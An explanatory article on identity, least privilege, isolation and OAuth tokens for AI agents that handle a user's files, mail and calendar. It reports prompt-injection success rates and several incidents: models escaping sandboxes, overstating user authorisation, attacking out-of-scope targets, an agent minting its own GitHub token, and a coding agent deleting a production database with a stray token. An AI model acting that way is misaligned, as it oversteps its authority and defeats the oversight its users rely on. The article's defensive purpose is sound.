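# Access, identity and isolation for AI agents that can use files, email and calendars

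## What a local agent can do with its user's access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can open a file, move an appointment or send a message, while a chatbot only returns text. Many agents run on ordinary laptops, including self-hosted ones such as OpenClaw, which people install and maintain themselves. The harm an agent can do depends partly on how well it behaves and partly on what it can access. Engineers call the damage a failure could do, given that access, the blast radius.

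A self-employed consultant might run a local agent on her laptop to sort her incoming mail, propose meeting times to clients, and save invoices from attachments into a folder. These are routine clerical jobs, but together they give the agent access to all her email, her calendar and her disk.

### From the model's output to the changed file

Suppose a supplier emails the consultant an invoice as a PDF. The agent program, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the consultant's instructions, a list of available tools and the text of the message. The model usually runs on a provider's servers and has no direct contact with the laptop. It returns a tool call, which is a structured-text request that names a tool (here, one that saves attachments) and gives details such as the file name and destination. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu,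 Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that repeat this exchange in a loop. In an example similar to the consultant's case, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file, and the agent searches the emails, retrieves the mentions and writes the summary to disk.

Training makes some requests less likely, but the model can name any tool and any path in a call. The agent program makes the first possible permission check when it receives the call. It can refuse a path outside the invoice folder or ask the user to approve the action. Whether it does so depends on the developer and the settings. If the program doesn't block the call, it runs the tool itself or hands the request to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

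The tool then asks the operating system to create the file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the account running the process may write in that folder. The kernel has no access to the email, the consultant's instruction or the model's reasons. If the account has permission, the kernel creates the file, and the agent program reports the result to the model as more text. Some products add a check before the model reads this result. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that two of its desktop products route tool calls through proxies that enforce file and network rules and can inspect results.

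An outgoing message takes the same route as far as the tool, which then contacts the mail provider and presents a token, a piece of data that proves to a service what its holder may do. The provider checks that the token is valid and that its scopes, the named permissions attached to it, include sending mail. Agents usually have delegated access, meaning they act for a named user within that user's permissions, so the provider sends the message as the consultant's own. The laptop's kernel checks only that the process may open a network connection.

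### Why the agent inherits everything the user can open

Operating systems grant permissions and attribute actions to identities called principals. On a personal computer, the principal is nearly always the user's account. When the consultant starts a program, it runs under her account, and the kernel treats its requests as hers. A word processor can therefore read her tax return and the keys she uses to log in to other computers, though it needs neither. This design comes from shared machines, where the main task was to protect each user's files from other users, and designers could presume that a program would do what the person who started it wanted.

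A local agent has ambient authority, meaning that it gets the permissions of the account it runs under without asking for them. On most desktops, any program the user starts can open much of the home folder, although macOS asks before an application opens certain folders. Phones separate apps more strictly. Microsoft's security researchers advise against running OpenClaw on a standard personal or work computer because it takes on the trust and risk of the machine and of every identity it can use.

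In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. For ordinary software, a developer can approximate this by examining the code and listing what it uses. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed code to examine in this way, because the permissions it needs depend on what the user has just typed. For example, an agent asked to comment on an entry in a project tracker needs write access to one comment box, but if the user then asks for a summary of the entry, it needs no write access at all. It is easier to grant the agent broad standing access that covers anything the user might ask, but this violates least privilege.

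Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a related failure. A compiler on a commercial computer system had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user without permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions for someone who lacks them.

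The compiler took instructions from outsiders only through a file name. An agent that reads email takes in whole paragraphs from anyone who knows the address, and its model can't reliably separate text it should process from instructions it should follow. Developers can't simply forbid the agent to act on what it reads, because it is supposed to act when, for example, a client writes that a meeting has to move to Thursday. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustments from attacks by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

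### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. Users can ask for something malicious, run a destructive command they do not understand, or pass on someone else's attack. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher email an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine collaboration. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud-service credentials in the home folder, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions.

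A model can itself cause harm by making a mistake, such as misreading which folder to clean up, or by going beyond its authority in order to finish a task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (restrictions the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write or connect to) to complete a task. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and all were aimed at completing the user's task.

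Newer models are not consistently better at staying within their boundaries. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its boundaries or take steps that are hard to reverse. The British government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute tested the model in simulated hacking exercises with its safeguards switched off, so the result is weak evidence of how often a mail assistant would overreach.

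Outside attackers can target the conventional software around the model, but their distinctive method is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads so that the model follows them. The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, in settings that included email assistants. Of these attempts, 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The paper on the contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, so the companies whose models were tested were involved in the test.

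### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The technology news site The Decoder gave Gray Swan figures for the older Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

Newer models mostly have better results, but the tests differ, so the results can't be used to rank the models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test, it reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus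 5 on every injection test it includes, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in content. Hidden attacks are the kind that reach a mail assistant. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI's October figure for the successor, which implies that about 2.9% of hidden attacks still worked. A VentureBeat comparison from June 2026 found that, of four large developers, only Anthropic published how the attacks' success rate grows with repeated attempts.

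How an agent operates the computer matters as much as which model it uses. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Price can matter too. Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, largely matched the company's frontier models in some tests, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, notes that it trailed Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. A consultant who lets a cheap model click through her mail program is therefore probably more exposed because of both the model and the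 interface.

An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if it is tried often enough. Suppose a user's inbox receives 1,000 messages written to hijack an agent, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. At 4.7% each, 100 independent attempts would have broken Opus 4.5 about 99% of the time, but the rate measured in the benchmark was 63%. For Opus 4.7, at 0.1% each, the same calculation gives 9.5% against a measured 5 to 6%, though rounding in the 0.1% could explain that gap. One reason attempts are not independent is that some targets are more vulnerable than others, which an average hides. If 5% of set-ups fell to one attack in 50 and the rest fell to none, the average would still be 0.1%, but 1,000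 messages would break only the vulnerable 5%. Copies of the same message also tend to succeed or fail together.

An attacker who can test messages against the same model beforehand will send only text that worked, and the chance that such a message succeeds may be far above 0.1%. The 63% figure shows how small rates accumulate over a large inbox, but the actual risk for any particular inbox could be higher or lower.

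### Why training and filters cannot carry the load alone

Training and filters (separate classifiers that screen what enters or leaves the model) make attacks less likely to work but don't limit the damage when one does. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a check refusing 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for attackers to find, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule. Filters also need something unusual to detect. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee issued the instruction themselves, so nothing marked it as hostile. If an attack gets through, the log shows a successful, authorised request.

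The best argument for relying on the model to resist attacks is the recent record, especially that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a real advance. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%, and attacks on the same model did succeed in the general test. Low scores may also reflect tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is partly why OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find remaining weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor with an interest in finding problems, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

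A limit outside the model applies whatever the cause of the failure. A sandbox can hide the credentials file. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, can keep the rest of the disk out of view. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Egress control limits where data can go when it leaves the agent's environment and what form it can take, often through an allowlist, which blocks everything not on it. A credential broker is software that holds tokens outside the agent's reach and attaches them to permitted requests, so the agent can use a mail account without having its token. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound connections would have worked in the phishing exercise.

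### What could go wrong for the consultant

With her full access behind it, each of the assistant's jobs has a worst outcome out of proportion to the work.

| Job | What it touches | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | Every incoming message, including contracts and password-reset links | An attacker reads the mailbox, takes over other accounts through reset links and has the warnings deleted |
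| Proposing meeting times | Calendar entries, client addresses, the ability to send mail | Clients receive messages in her name, for example with new bank details for her fees |
| Saving invoices | Attachments from strangers, the laptop's disk | The agent destroys or leaks any file her account can open |

Narrower permissions reduce some of these losses more than others. If the assistant can write only to the invoice folder, an attack through an attachment can no longer wipe her client files. It can still leave a forged invoice there for her to pay, because the assistant's job requires it to accept documents from outsiders. If a single process does all the jobs, an instruction hidden in a PDF can also make it send mail, although only the scheduling job needs that permission. Because the process runs under her account and holds her tokens, the laptop and the mail provider will both record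 its actions as hers.

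## Which identity the agent acts under

A local agent that uses online services acts under at least two identities, because the laptop's kernel checks the account and the mail provider checks the token. Changing one identity does not change the other.

The identity an agent acts under determines what it can reach, whose name appears in the logs, and what the owner has to disable when something goes wrong. If a person and an agent share an identity, disabling it locks out both.

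Four arrangements cover most cases. On the computer, the agent can run under the user's own account or a separate local account. At an online service, it can have delegated access that names both it and the user, or a full identity with its own mailbox. An owner can combine a separate local account with either kind of online access.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | How to cut it off | What tends to go wrong |
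|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own account | Everything the user can open | The user | Stop the program, and change any password it holds | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the user's |
| Separate local account | Files shared with that account or open to every account | The agent's account, for local actions only | Disable the account; the user's login still works | The agent's online access is still the user's |
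| Delegated access, agent named | The part of the user's data she consented to | The user and the application | Withdraw the application's consent | The consent covers more than the job needs |
| Own identity and mailbox | Whatever anyone has granted it | The agent, but not always who asked | Disable the identity | It gains rights that the people instructing it lack |

### The user's own account

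Most local agents start out running under the user's account because this needs no set-up. Many people also give the agent their passwords, so it acts as them in online services too. *Back to the Future* (August 2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects to both habits because they undermine non-repudiation. Non-repudiation is the ability to show that a particular person authorised an act, so that they can't credibly deny it later. If a client pays a fee into a thief's bank account after a message from the consultant's address, the logs can't show whether the consultant or the agent wrote the message.

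Stopping the program is also not enough to cut off access if someone has copied the credentials it held. If it had her mail password, she has to change it and sign in again on her phone and every other device.

When an agent logs in with a person's credentials, the business that runs the service may be unable to tell that it is dealing with a program, so it can't apply stricter rules to agents. NIST notes that FIDO, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that would belong to an agent but be tied to its user. That work is at an early stage.

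An agent set up to avoid impersonating its user can still end up doing so. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. The protocol's rules warn against using it for sensitive information, but it could still be used to request a password. If the user entered the password, the agent could impersonate her.

### A separate account on the laptop

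The kernel's check on accounts can also keep an agent out of its user's files. Each file has an access control list, which names the accounts that may read or change it. If the agent runs under its own account, the kernel will block it from opening the consultant's tax return unless she has shared the file or left it open to everyone.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) applies this method to Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a user's applications. As of October 2025, the feature was experimental and off by default. Once the user turns it on, Windows creates a standard (non-administrator) account and runs the agent's applications under it in a separate desktop session. The user can share files with this account as she would with a colleague who uses the same machine, and can withdraw access later. Agents that integrate with Windows must also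 be signed by a trusted source, so that Microsoft can block any that turn out to be malicious.

Although the agent in that preview had a separate account, it could still access some of the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop or Pictures, and anything on the computer that was open to all accounts. It needed the user's authorisation only to go beyond these. Many self-employed people keep most of what a thief would want in Documents and Downloads.

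Microsoft said support for its online identities was still to come, so the new account identified the agent only on the laptop. Local accounts generally have this limit. If the consultant's agent holds a token for her mailbox, the mail provider accepts the token whichever local account sends it. Disabling the agent's account stops the agent on that laptop, but a thief who has copied the token can use it until it expires or the provider withdraws it.

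If an agent has no such built-in support, its user can create a standard account on Windows, macOS or Linux and install the agent there. The protection depends on which folders she shares with that account and whether she gives it administrator rights when something fails to install.

### Delegated access that names the agent

Online services usually handle delegation through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account at another service without the password. The agent program sends the consultant to the mail provider's sign-in page. The provider shows her the application's name and the permissions it is requesting. If she agrees, the provider issues a token tied to her account and that application, which the agent sends with each request.

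The agent can then do only what the consultant is allowed to do herself and has consented to let it do. If she loses access to a client's shared calendar, the agent loses it too. NIST believes this existing pattern can work for many uses of agents.

The provider can log the application's name beside the user's, although providers differ in how much of this they show the account holder. The name is usually the one the developer registered for the software product, so a copy on the consultant's laptop and a forgotten copy on her old machine can appear in the log as the same application. She can stop both copies from accessing her account by withdrawing consent in her account settings, and her own devices stay signed in.

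Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a narrower version of this. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for a single session, which can be revoked without revoking the user's credentials.

Delegation limits the agent to the consultant's own rights, but those are extensive. Consent to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox, including messages from her bank. The agent also sends messages from her address, and nothing shows the client who receives one that a program wrote it.

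### An identity of the agent's own

An organisation can instead treat an agent somewhat like a new employee, with its own directory entry, credentials and, if needed, a mailbox. Many organisations keep their staff accounts in a directory called Microsoft Entra. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft began previewing in 2025, adds agents to that directory as a distinct kind of identity, so administrators can list them, set their access rules and disable them. An agent that needs a mailbox can have a linked account that works much like an employee's.

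In advice published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The identity should stay the same, while any additional rights should expire when the job that needed them ends. Microsoft warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because the owner then can't tell them apart in the logs or cut off one without disrupting the rest. It also recommends a shutdown procedure that invalidates the agent's credentials and tokens, since stopping the program leaves them valid.

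The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also asks developers to make each agent a distinct principal, with an identity based on its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In a typical scheme, the agent signs a challenge from the service with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the matching public key. An impostor who knows only the agent's name can't produce a valid signature. The agencies also want operators to keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

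If the consultant's assistant had its own mailbox, it would write to clients from its own address. Clients could see that they were not writing to her directly, and an attacker who hijacked the assistant could not send mail from her address. The assistant would see only the messages she forwarded or others sent to it.

Such an identity starts with almost no permissions but tends to accumulate them. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick, then adds write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, without rethinking the role. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can combine data across all of them and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

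### How a shared agent becomes a confused deputy

Suppose the consultant hires a bookkeeper and a junior researcher, and all three give instructions to one agent that has its own identity. The agent can read the contracts folder because the bookkeeper's work requires it. The researcher has no access to that folder, but he can ask the agent what each subcontractor earns. The file server returns the contracts because the agent has permission to read them. The agent answers him, and the log shows that it read a folder it was allowed to read. No attacker is involved, and the model has followed an ordinary instruction from a colleague.

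Hardy's compiler failed in the same way. If *A* is everything the agent is allowed to do and *R* is everything the person asking is allowed to do, that person could potentially do anything in *A* or *R*. Giving the agent more access therefore increases what each person who can instruct it could do. Stronger authentication doesn't help, because the file server has already identified the agent correctly and has no information about who asked it to act.

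The six agencies illustrate this with invented but realistic scenarios. In one, an organisation gives an agent write access across the file system to install software updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. In another, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents have come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

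The remedy is to permit only actions in both *A* and *R*. The agent program must pass the service proof of who is asking, and the service must check that person's rights as well as the agent's. A name typed into the prompt isn't proof, because anyone can type a colleague's name. Microsoft advises services to check identity, role and scope again on every call, rather than trust that the software coordinating the agent has already done so.

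Even with this check, an agent that has read the contracts for the bookkeeper can repeat the figures to the researcher without contacting the file server again, if the text is still in its working memory. The check also does little against prompt injection. If a stranger's email hijacks the consultant's assistant, the mail provider receives the request under the consultant's identity and checks her rights.

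### Should an agent be a separate principal?

Security specialists disagree about whether an agent should be a separate principal or an extension of its user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists agent identities and delegated authority among the field's complex long-term questions.

The main arguments for a separate principal are that an investigator can see which actions were the agent's, and that the owner can disable the agent while people carry on working. Organisations can also set rules for agents that would be too restrictive for staff, such as a ban on sending mail outside the company. Much of the industry favours separate principals. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request for information, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation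 as supporters of distinct, verifiable agent identities that can be revoked at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity or security services, as does Microsoft, so their support is weaker evidence than support from disinterested parties would be.

When an agent acts under its user's identity, the user's limits still apply, so the agent can't become a way around them. Nobody has to work out a new set of permissions, and for one person with one agent, there is much less to administer. However, the agent also inherits far more access than its jobs need.

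Both sides have identified a real failure, and a system can avoid most of each by using both the agent's identity and the user's in every decision. The agent's identity can be logged and disabled, and the user's identity sets the upper limit on what the agent may do. NIST's August post takes roughly this position, calling for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. In May 2026, Anthropic described the broader question as unresolved, but wrote that the answer "may be a blend of the two".

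However, any blend of identities has to be specified in advance. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's delegated permissions or a mix of the two. Investigations after an incident then stall, even when the logs are complete, because nobody can tell whose authority an action relied on. Some work also has no user whose permissions could limit the agent. For example, an agent that sorts a company's general inquiries overnight may not be acting for any specific person, so it needs its own permissions and a named owner who is accountable for them.

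### What NIST has asked

NIST has not yet settled these questions. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to gather views on a possible demonstration project. Its questions include what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

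The paper also raises questions about authority: how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that approvals can be traced. Another problem it raises is that an agent may combine several pieces of information that a user is allowed to see into a result that the user is not allowed to see. Checking both identities doesn't solve this. The paper's questions about logging are how to make records of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof, and how to connect them to a human authorisation.

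The project focuses on businesses, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Booth and colleagues leave agents used by individuals for possible later work, so the initial scope excludes sole traders. Managing calendars is still one of the project's example tasks.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. The centre has since released a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). NIST also drew on the comments, and on discussions with industry, for its August post. The post's main conclusion is that agents are bringing back old mistakes, including shared passwords, long-lived credentials, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval. According to the post,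 existing standards already provide much of what businesses need. The post is less optimistic about consumers, and warns that they will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

### What six cyber agencies advised

The six-agency guidance of May 2026 is more restrictive. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends starting with limited access and autonomy and expanding them only as evaluations support. Until security practices and standards mature, it says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

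Two of its examples of excessive permissions closely resemble the consultant's case. One is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and the other is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both mistakes come from giving an agent its own organisation-wide rights when delegated access would have limited it to one person's data.

The agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can affect far more people than one consultant's clients, but their reasoning still applies to her. A mailbox that contains contracts and password-reset links is sensitive, so a strict reading of their guidance would rule out letting the assistant sort it. Saving invoices from a separate address is much easier to defend as low-risk. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, and an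 ordinary mail rule can forward messages from known suppliers without a language model.

The advice may be too cautious for people who would benefit from giving an agent more access. Anthropic argues that the more capable agents become, the more people lose by not using them, and that strong limits on an agent's environment can make wider use acceptable. But those limits have to be in place first, and a standard installation under the user's own account has few of them.

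### What a log needs to show who authorised an action

A log of only the model's replies is of little use after an incident because it omits the tool calls and permission decisions that followed. The first eight rows below are the fields Microsoft lists as needed to establish what happened and under whose authority. The example, in which the consultant's assistant proposes a meeting, is invented.

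| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The assistant on the consultant's laptop |
| User it acted for | The consultant |
| Role used | Scheduling |
| Effective scope | Read the calendar, send mail |
| Resource | The message thread with one client |
| Action | Sent one message offering two times |
| Timestamp | 3 December, 10:42 |
| Correlation ID | A number repeated in every system's record of this job |
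| Instruction and its source | The consultant's standing rule, triggered by the client's email |
| Approval | The consultant approved this exact text at 10:41 |

The agent program, the tool and the mail provider each keep their own log, and a shared correlation ID lets an investigator follow one job through all of them. Without it, she has to match entries by timestamp, which becomes unreliable when an agent performs many actions a minute.

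The last two rows help separate what the person wanted from what the agent did. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions asked for this distinction. The distinction matters most after a prompt injection. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send new bank details to a client, the agent, user, role and scope would all look normal, and the source of the instruction would be the first sign of trouble. If the agent program can't identify that source, it can at least record which messages and files the model had read.

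The agencies also advise recording changes to an agent's permissions, running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a human has reviewed it. An agent under the consultant's own account doesn't meet the second recommendation, because it can edit any log file she can. The agencies warn, however, that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive. A record of every prompt would also contain copies of her clients' confidential mail.

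### An identity for the consultant's assistant

The best arrangement for the consultant's three jobs is a separate standard account on the laptop, with delegated access to her mail and calendar. If the mail provider and the agent program allow it, she should also register her copy of the assistant with the provider as a separate application, so that the application's name in the log refers only to her copy.

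The local account keeps the assistant away from her other files and lets her store its logs where it can't change them. Delegated access keeps it within both her own rights online and the permissions she has consented to. To cut it off, she has to both disable the local account and withdraw the application's consent. Neither step affects her own logins.

Giving the assistant a full identity with its own mailbox would add little while it sorts her mail, because she would still have to share her whole mailbox with it. She is also the only person giving it instructions, so nobody else's permissions need checking. The main disadvantage of delegation is that clients still receive the assistant's messages from her address, so a hijacked assistant could exploit their trust in her.

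If she follows the agencies' advice and stops using the assistant to sort mail, a separate mailbox for the assistant becomes the better option. A mail rule could forward supplier invoices to that mailbox, she could share only her free and busy times with the assistant, and it would need no token for her account. If she hires staff who also instruct the assistant, it will need its own identity and a check on the rights of whoever makes each request.

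Microsoft recommends practising the shutdown before an emergency. The consultant can do this by disabling the assistant one quiet afternoon, then checking that it can no longer read her mail and that her phone still can.

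## How access tokens are issued, stored and withdrawn

The tokens that give the consultant's assistant delegated access to her mail and calendar are usually bearer tokens. A service accepts a bearer token from anyone who presents it, so a thief with a copy can do whatever the assistant could do with it. The possible damage depends on what the token permits, how long it lasts and where the agent program keeps it.

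### From the consent screen to the token

Agent programs normally get their tokens through OAuth's authorisation code grant. When the consultant connects her assistant to her mail account, the grant works like this:

1. The agent program opens the provider's sign-in page in her browser. Its request includes the application's ID, the scopes it wants, and a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of a random secret it has just generated.
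2. She signs in on the provider's own page, so the program never handles her password. The provider then shows a consent screen listing the scopes.
3. If she agrees, the provider redirects her browser to an address on the laptop where the program is listening, and includes an authorisation code. The code works once and expires within minutes.
4. The program sends the provider the code and the random secret. The provider checks the secret against the hash, so another program that intercepted the code can't use it.
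5. The provider returns an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which can last for months or until she withdraws consent.
6. The program sends the access token with each request. When it expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking her again.

One click can therefore give an agent months of access. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that most Microsoft 365 set-ups let an employee connect an agent to a work mailbox this way. An administrator can restrict employee consent to verified publishers and low-risk permissions, or turn it off.

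An agent can also start a grant that nobody planned. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe such a case in an August 2026 post about Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. During an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read its own program's source code and rebuilt the sign-in process, using a version of OAuth in which the user enters a short code on the provider's website. It then prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new access and refresh tokens to disk. The surrounding software was supposed to control the agent's access, but the agent had replaced the token it was given with one it obtained itself.

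### Which programs can read the tokens

| Item | Usual lifetime | Where a local agent usually keeps it | What else could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation code | Minutes, for one use | Memory, after it passes through the browser | The browser and its extensions, but the code is useless without the program's secret |
| Access token | About an hour | The agent program's memory, sometimes also a file | Programs allowed to inspect that memory or open the file |
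| Refresh token | Months, or until the user withdraws consent | The operating system's credential store or a file in the home folder | Depends on the store; most programs under the user's account can open the file |

Credential stores encrypt their contents but differ in how well they protect them from other programs. The macOS keychain records which applications may read an item and asks the user for permission when another application tries. On Windows, Credential Manager protects stored secrets mainly from other accounts, so a program running under the same account can generally retrieve them. Most Linux desktops unlock the store when the user logs in, and other programs in the same session can then read it.

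The agent's own tools can also open a token file. If the assistant runs under the consultant's account and keeps its refresh token in her home folder, the model can request that file the same way it requests an invoice.

Developers also supply keys through environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. By default, the program passes them to any other program it starts. An agent looking for one setting can easily read them all. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a coding assistant failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

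### The token PocketOS had left in a file

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting and recreating a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

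The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. In a passage reproduced by The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Railway's set-up process gave no warning that the token also had "blanket authority" over the rest of Railway's programming interface, including the command to delete volumes. The agent sent that command, which deleted the production data and recent backups in nine seconds.

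PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The article also advised caution because part of the story came from the chatbot's own explanation. A model's account of why it did something is weak evidence. Crane's explanation of the token doesn't rely on the chatbot's account, but he had some interest in stressing Railway's part in the failure over his own company's decision to keep the token in a readable file.

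The agent used a stray token instead of its own, so limits on its own token would not have helped. The deletion would have failed if the stray token had covered only domains, or if it had expired soon after PocketOS created it. The consultant could have the same problem if an old backup script in her home folder contains a password for her mail account. Before she installs the assistant, she should search for such credentials and cancel any she no longer needs.

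### Token exchange

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the user and the application, but it may not show which agent is acting or for what task. If the consultant's assistant gives a second agent part of a job along with its own token, the second agent gets all of the first one's access, including access it may not need.

Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another with different contents. The program sends the authorisation server (the part of the provider that issues tokens) a subject token representing the user. It can add an actor token representing the agent, and it can name the service and scope it needs. If the server's rules allow the request, it issues a new token. For an assistant that needs to read the consultant's calendar, the main contents might be:

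```json
{
  "sub": "consultant",
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-assistant" },
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796295000
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user whose data the token covers, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The audience field, `aud`, identifies the only service that should accept the token. The scope lets the assistant read the calendar but not change it. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:50 UTC on 3 December 2026. Anyone holding the token can read these fields, but the server signs the whole token, so the calendar service will reject it if someone changes them.

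Without the `act` field, the token would identify only the consultant, and the calendar service's log would not show that the assistant had acted for her, just as if it had signed in as her. If the assistant delegates to another agent, the new token can list both agents. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents in the chain as information only.

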